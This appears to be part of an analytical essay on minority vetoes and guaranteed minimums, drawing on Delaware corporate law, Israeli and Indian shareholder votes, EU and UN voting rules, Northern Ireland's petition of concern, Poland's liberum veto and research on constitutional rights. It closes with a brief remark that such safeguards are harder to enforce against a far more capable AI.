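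In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court gave controlling shareholders a way to protect buyouts from most legal challenges. To qualify, the controller had to make the buyout conditional from the start on approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders, which gave the minority a veto. Judges would then defer to that approval. In 2024, in a case about the dating company Match Group, the court extended both requirements to other deals that give a controller a special benefit.

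The state's legislature reversed much of this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. A buyout that takes a company private still needs both approvals for protection from lawsuits. For other deals, either one is enough, so a controller can avoid the shareholders' vote by using a committee of directors whom the board considers disinterested.

The statute also contains a power measure. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and comparable managerial power. A founder who runs the company with 33 percent of the votes falls just outside the definition. She has the same reason to stay below a third as S had to destroy a unit of its own wealth.

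A Clearway Energy shareholder challenged the statute in a lawsuit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute on 27 February 2026, including its protection from lawsuits and its application to earlier deals (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*).

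Supporters of the change wanted predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes a period of uncertainty after decisions such as Match Group. Companies could also leave, as Tesla did in 2024 when it moved its legal home to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. The controllers' outside option therefore limited how far Delaware could protect minority shareholders. But a committee of independent directors is probably a weaker safeguard than a vote by minority shareholders. Fried, Kamar and Yafeh's *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020) describes independent directors as often insufficient, because the controller typically appoints them.

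### Shareholder vetoes in Israel and India

Delaware's record is weak evidence of how well a minority veto works, because controlling shareholders there choose when to propose a deal and whether to offer the veto. Companies tend to hold votes they expect to win, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that shareholders have no influence. A 2011 Israeli reform avoided much of this problem by setting deadlines for votes on existing pay.

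The reform covered the pay of controlling shareholders and their relatives who worked as executives or directors. Previously, pay above a low statutory amount needed the votes of a third of the minority shareholders, and the approval never expired. Afterwards, such pay needed approval from a majority of the minority every three years. Fried and colleagues followed about 4,900 executives at 554 firms from 2008 to 2015, and compared controllers and their relatives with other executives, whose pay did not need the minority's approval.

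Controllers and their relatives earned 13 to 17 percent less than they would have without the reform. Among those who took a pay cut, nearly a quarter lost at least 30 percent. Rami Levy, who controlled a supermarket chain, had to halve his bonus to win the vote. Some left or stopped drawing significant pay. About 6 percent of controllers and relatives dropped off their firms' lists of the best-paid executives each year before the reform, and 9 to 12 percent did each year afterwards. About 50 of them stayed in office for little or no pay.

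The deadline probably mattered as much as the higher threshold. Under the old rule, a controller who failed to win approval for a raise kept his existing pay, so the minority could only stop him from taking more. Under the new rule, his pay fell to the statutory amount once the old approval ran out, which made the minority's veto stronger. Pay fell by about 20 percent at firms whose first deadline came in 2011, which had the least time to prepare. Likewise, a veto for W1 would do little about a share that S already had, unless the agreement expired.

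The estimates were smaller and less certain for each firm's two best-paid executives. Fried and colleagues found no sign that controllers took more money as dividends instead. At the 108 firms with data, the value of other deals with related parties fell by about half relative to the firms' assets, though it is unclear how much of that decline came from bad deals. The reform didn't noticeably raise the market value of firms where controllers took pay cuts, which is not surprising because it affected only a few salaries.

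India's rule covers a wider range of transactions. Its Companies Act of 2013 required shareholders to vote on material deals with related parties, as He, Jain and Sunder (2020) explain in *Disclosure and Shareholder Voting*. India's later listing rules count a year's deals with the same party together toward the size that triggers a vote, so a controller can't avoid a vote by splitting a large deal into small ones.

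Li (2021), in *Do Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Reduce Expropriation?*, compared changes at firms affected by India's voting rule with changes at other firms over the same period (a difference-in-differences analysis). Li found that the rule helped reduce expropriation and that minority shareholders actively opposed proposals. According to Fried and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, investors reacted positively to the reform at firms with many related-party deals, and such deals became more closely associated with profits.

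The association with profits suggests that the vote screened out bad deals more often than good ones. A total ban would also block useful deals within a business group, such as one firm supplying another or lending it money when banks won't. If the higher profits had another cause, such as better business conditions for these groups, the vote deserves less credit. The case for a minority veto is therefore strongest for pay in Israel, where the law set the timing and other executives at the same firms provide a comparison.

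### Large and small states

No single state controls the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on laws, but Germany has nearly 150 times as many people as Malta. Most laws proposed by the European Commission need the votes of at least 55 percent of the states, which means 15, and those states must together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. To limit the power of large states, opponents with more than 35 percent of the population can block a proposal on population grounds only if there are at least four of them.

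The table applies these rules to approximate populations for 2025.

| States in favour | Number of states | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest | 5 | 66% | Fails |
| The fifteen smallest | 15 | 14% | Fails |
| All but the thirteen smallest | 14 | 90% | Fails |
| All but Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 53% | Passes |
| All but Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | 53% | Fails |

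Small states are well protected if they act together, since thirteen of them, with less than a tenth of the population between them, can block a law. Unlike a majority-of-the-minority rule, these thresholds stay the same whoever would benefit. A law that mainly helps Germany needs the same votes as one that mainly helps Malta, so nobody has to decide which laws favour the powerful.

The four-state rule is easy to satisfy. Germany, France and Italy can't block a law by themselves, but they can if Malta joins them, so they need to persuade or pay only one small government. The rule barely changes the standard indices of voting power. Of the roughly 134 million possible combinations of states, it turns only about two dozen from losing into winning. The indices may understate the rule's importance, because a pact among three large neighbours is much more likely than most combinations.

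In the EU, taxation, most foreign policy and some other matters require unanimity, so a single government can hold out for concessions. In December 2023 Hungary blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine. Days earlier, the Commission had released about €10 billion in frozen funds for Hungary. It said Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms, while critics saw an attempt to buy Hungary's cooperation. Hungary let the aid through in February 2024. Such cases attract attention because they are unusual. Governments settle most disagreements before a vote, so voting records don't show how much the small states had to concede.

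The United Nations Security Council gives the veto to powerful states. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block it. Smaller states objected to the veto during the 1945 negotiations over the UN Charter, but the great powers would not join without it. The veto does much more than ensure that these five states are no worse off inside the UN than outside. In February 2022, for example, Russia used it to stop a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The weaker members can't take the veto away, because all five must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

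### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. It created an Assembly in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, can block each other. Most proposals need a simple majority, but if 30 members sign a *petition of concern*, the proposal needs cross-community support. This usually means 60 percent of those voting, including at least 40 percent of voting unionists and 40 percent of voting nationalists. Voters elected 37 unionists in 2022, so if everyone votes, 23 of them can defeat a bill under this rule.

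Parties used the petition most heavily between 2011 and 2016. Professor Tonge told Parliament that there were 115 petitions in those years, including 86 from unionist parties (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021). The reference page *Petition of Concern* gives a total of 159 from 1998 to October 2019, so more than 70 percent came in those five years.

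The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) held 38 of the 108 seats at the time and was the only party that could petition alone. The Assembly received 60 petitions in one year, a number that The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* attributes largely to welfare reform. A safeguard for a community had come to let one large party veto ordinary policy. The DUP also used it to stop same-sex marriage in 2015, after a narrow majority of the Assembly voted in favour. Gay couples were also a minority, but the rules gave vetoes only to unionists and nationalists. Members who belong to neither community can help a proposal reach 60 percent, but they have no 40 percent requirement of their own.

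In 2020 Northern Ireland's parties promised to use petitions of concern only as a last resort. The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* now requires a petition to have support from at least two parties, or from independent members in place of one or both. Signatories must confirm the petition after 14 days, and they can't use one against sanctions for a member's conduct or the vote on a bill's general principles.

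These changes have not stopped contentious petitions. Two parties from the same community can satisfy the new requirement. In June 2026 the DUP petitioned against raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, and four Ulster Unionists supplied the last signatures, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*. The Ulster Unionist leader called the proposal flawed and wanted separate legislation.

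*Unionist veto recalls the Orange state* (Irish Republican News, 2026) reports that in November unionist parties defeated a bill that would have required a staffing plan for Irish-language schools. The DUP's education minister argued that he was already doing that work. He may have been right, but a petition of concern can block a proposal without any finding that it would harm the community blocking it.

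The Assembly was also slow to put the reforms into its rules. The parties had agreed not to petition against motions without legal effect, but agendaNi describes a petition against such a motion in January 2026, before the relevant rules existed. The Assembly's procedures committee has since proposed those rules. They include an optional limit on using several petitions in a row to delay a bill, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*.

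Petitions have been less common since 2016, but that doesn't prove the reform worked. The DUP fell to 28 seats in 2017, too few to petition alone, and the Assembly did not function from 2017 to 2020 or for most of 2022 and 2023. Both shutdowns resulted from another veto, which each side holds because a unionist and a nationalist lead the government jointly and neither can stay in office without the other. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, brought the government down in 2017 by withdrawing its minister, and the DUP did the same in 2022.

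A neutral judge could restrict petitions to real threats. The human rights group CAJ (2023) suggested that Northern Ireland's Human Rights Commission decide whether each petition is valid. Another option was to replace the community vetoes with a threshold such as 65 percent of all members, but a Northern Ireland Assembly committee found no consensus for it. Under that rule, any 32 members of the present 90-seat Assembly could block a proposal, whichever community they came from. This would also protect members outside the two communities, but a community that shrank below 32 seats could no longer block a proposal on its own.

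### Vetoes in Poland and the American South

Northern Ireland requires at least 30 members to start a veto, but in the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth any single deputy in the parliament, the Sejm, could use one. This *liberum veto* stopped the proceedings and cancelled everything the session had already passed. The Sejm had long decided by unanimity as a matter of custom, and deputies usually persuaded objectors to give way. In 1652 a single deputy's objection ended a session for the first time. Between 1573 and 1763, about a third of the roughly 150 sessions passed no laws. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session finished its work.

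Nobles valued the liberum veto as protection against the king, but magnates and foreign governments bought vetoes from poor deputies. Russia supported the veto because a neighbour that couldn't raise taxes or a large army was no danger to it. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the last of Poland-Lithuania between them.

The veto may not have caused this decline by itself. The custom of unanimity had worked for generations before the magnates became so dominant, and powerful neighbours might have overrun a better-governed Poland too. But the veto let outsiders block reform cheaply. If W1 can veto a decision that matters a great deal to someone else, that person may pay W1 to do so, and part of the harm falls on W2.

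John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former US vice president, thought the Polish example encouraging. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, a year after his death, he noted that Poland had lasted for some two centuries under a rule of unanimity. He argued that a numerical majority would exploit everyone else unless each major interest could block the government's actions. The interests would then have to compromise. He called this arrangement the *concurrent majority*.

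Calhoun devised his minority veto to protect slaveholders. The slave states were losing influence in Congress as the free states' population grew, and he wanted them to be able to stop the rest of the country from acting against slavery. Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850, but his scheme gave them neither a vote nor a veto. Slaveholders were a national minority with nearly absolute power over the people they enslaved, so a veto for them made the weakest people in the system less safe. Calhoun's general argument about majorities is close to the one for minority vetoes today, but it doesn't settle which groups should hold them, and a group without power has little say in that choice.

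### Shared vetoes and limits on power

Famous cases such as Poland are a biased sample, because people remember vetoes that caused a crisis and forget those that quietly prevented abuse. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) instead uses data on 19 institutions in 180 countries and sorts the institutions into three types. *Inclusive* institutions guarantee groups a part in decisions, for instance through mutual vetoes, reserved seats or compulsory coalitions. *Dispersive* institutions give power to regions. *Constraining* institutions, such as independent courts and protections for religious freedom, limit what anyone in power may do.

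Graham and colleagues tested whether the institutions of democracies between 1975 and 2015 predicted which countries would still be democracies five years later. They controlled for income, ethnic diversity, past breakdowns and other conditions. The last column of the table shows how much a country's estimated chance of remaining a democracy changes when it moves from a low level of each type (the 10th percentile) to a high one (the 90th).

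| Type of institution | All democracies | Democracies that ended a civil war in the past ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | No significant effect | Up 8.3% |
| Dispersive | No significant effect | Down 19.7% |
| Constraining | Higher chance of survival | Up 20.9% |

Among all democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in constraining institutions raised the estimated chance of surviving five years from 95.1 to 97.5 percent, which roughly halves the risk of breakdown. The effect also appeared in all ten groups of vulnerable countries studied, including poor countries and new democracies.

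Inclusive institutions helped democracy survive mainly after civil wars, when leaders may fear for their lives if they lose an election. In one of the tests, such institutions made democracy less likely to survive in countries with no current or recent civil war. Veto rights may therefore help end a conflict but do harm if they stay in place for decades.

The comparison is imperfect. A mutual veto is one of five components of the inclusive index, so the results don't isolate the effect of vetoes. The constraining index includes bans on ethnic parties, which could weaken a minority. A separate measure of how far legislatures can check the executive had no effect, so not every additional check on power helps. Democratic survival also differs from fair treatment of the weak, since a democracy can last a long time while neglecting a small group.

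Causation may also run partly from stability to institutions, since independent courts may be easier to create in stable democracies. The five-year gap reduces the risk that a developing crisis explains both the institutions and the breakdown. Graham and colleagues also used countries' legal and colonial histories to isolate differences in institutions that recent politics could not have caused, and the results held. However, this method works only if colonial history affects democratic survival through those institutions alone. It may also have affected education, wealth and relations between ethnic groups, which the statistical controls capture only in part.

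Selection could bias the results on vetoes in either direction. Countries often adopt power-sharing because they expect violence, which would make it look less effective than it is. But former enemies who agree to share power may already be more willing to compromise than those who don't, which would make it look more effective. The evidence from after civil wars is also limited, covering only 31 separate periods of democracy.

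### Constitutional rights and the people who defend them

A constitutional right is a guaranteed minimum that ordinary legislation can't remove. *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, examines whether such rights change what governments do, using statistical comparisons of many countries, survey experiments and case studies. It distinguishes rights that people exercise as individuals, such as free speech and freedom from torture, from rights they exercise through organizations, such as the rights to form political parties and trade unions and to practise a religion.

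Only the organizational rights were systematically associated with better government conduct. Countries that added a ban on torture to their constitutions did not generally torture less. In related work, Chilton and Versteeg found no sign that constitutional rights to education and healthcare led governments to spend more on them.

They argue that a right has an effect only if violating it has bad consequences for the government, and that organizations are better at imposing those consequences. Suppose a government takes 10 from each of 1,000 people, and fighting the measure in court would cost 500. Nobody would pay 500 to recover 10, but a union with all 1,000 as members could fight the case for 0.50 each. The union also already has lawyers, a way to reach its members and the ability to call a strike, and it has a strong reason to act because its existence is at stake. People who suffer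 torture, by contrast, may have little in common except the injury, and many of their fellow citizens may not sympathize with them.

Even well-organized groups can't always stop a determined government. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps because the rights slow repression but don't necessarily prevent it. The delay can still be valuable if an election or a change of leader comes in the meantime.

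Union strength could also explain the statistical result. A strong union movement can get the right to unionize into the constitution, and it can also defend its members without that right. If union strength produces both the right and the good treatment, writing the same right into another country's constitution might achieve little. Researchers can compare a country before and after it adopts a right, but unions may be growing stronger at the same time, and good measures of their strength are scarce. A right may also help an organization grow, so its long-run effect could be larger than the first years after adoption suggest.

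In either case, a guaranteed minimum is less secure if W1 has to enforce it alone. In Israel, the controller's pay lapsed unless shareholders approved it, so even scattered shareholders didn't have to sue anyone or organize a protest. With most constitutional rights, by contrast, the government acts first and the victims have to find a remedy. A guaranteed minimum for W1 could copy the Israeli arrangement by requiring S to prove at regular intervals that W1 has received it, and suspending S's own payments until S does so. That still requires a court or some other body that can withhold the payments, which is much easier to do to a company director than to a government or a far more capable AI.
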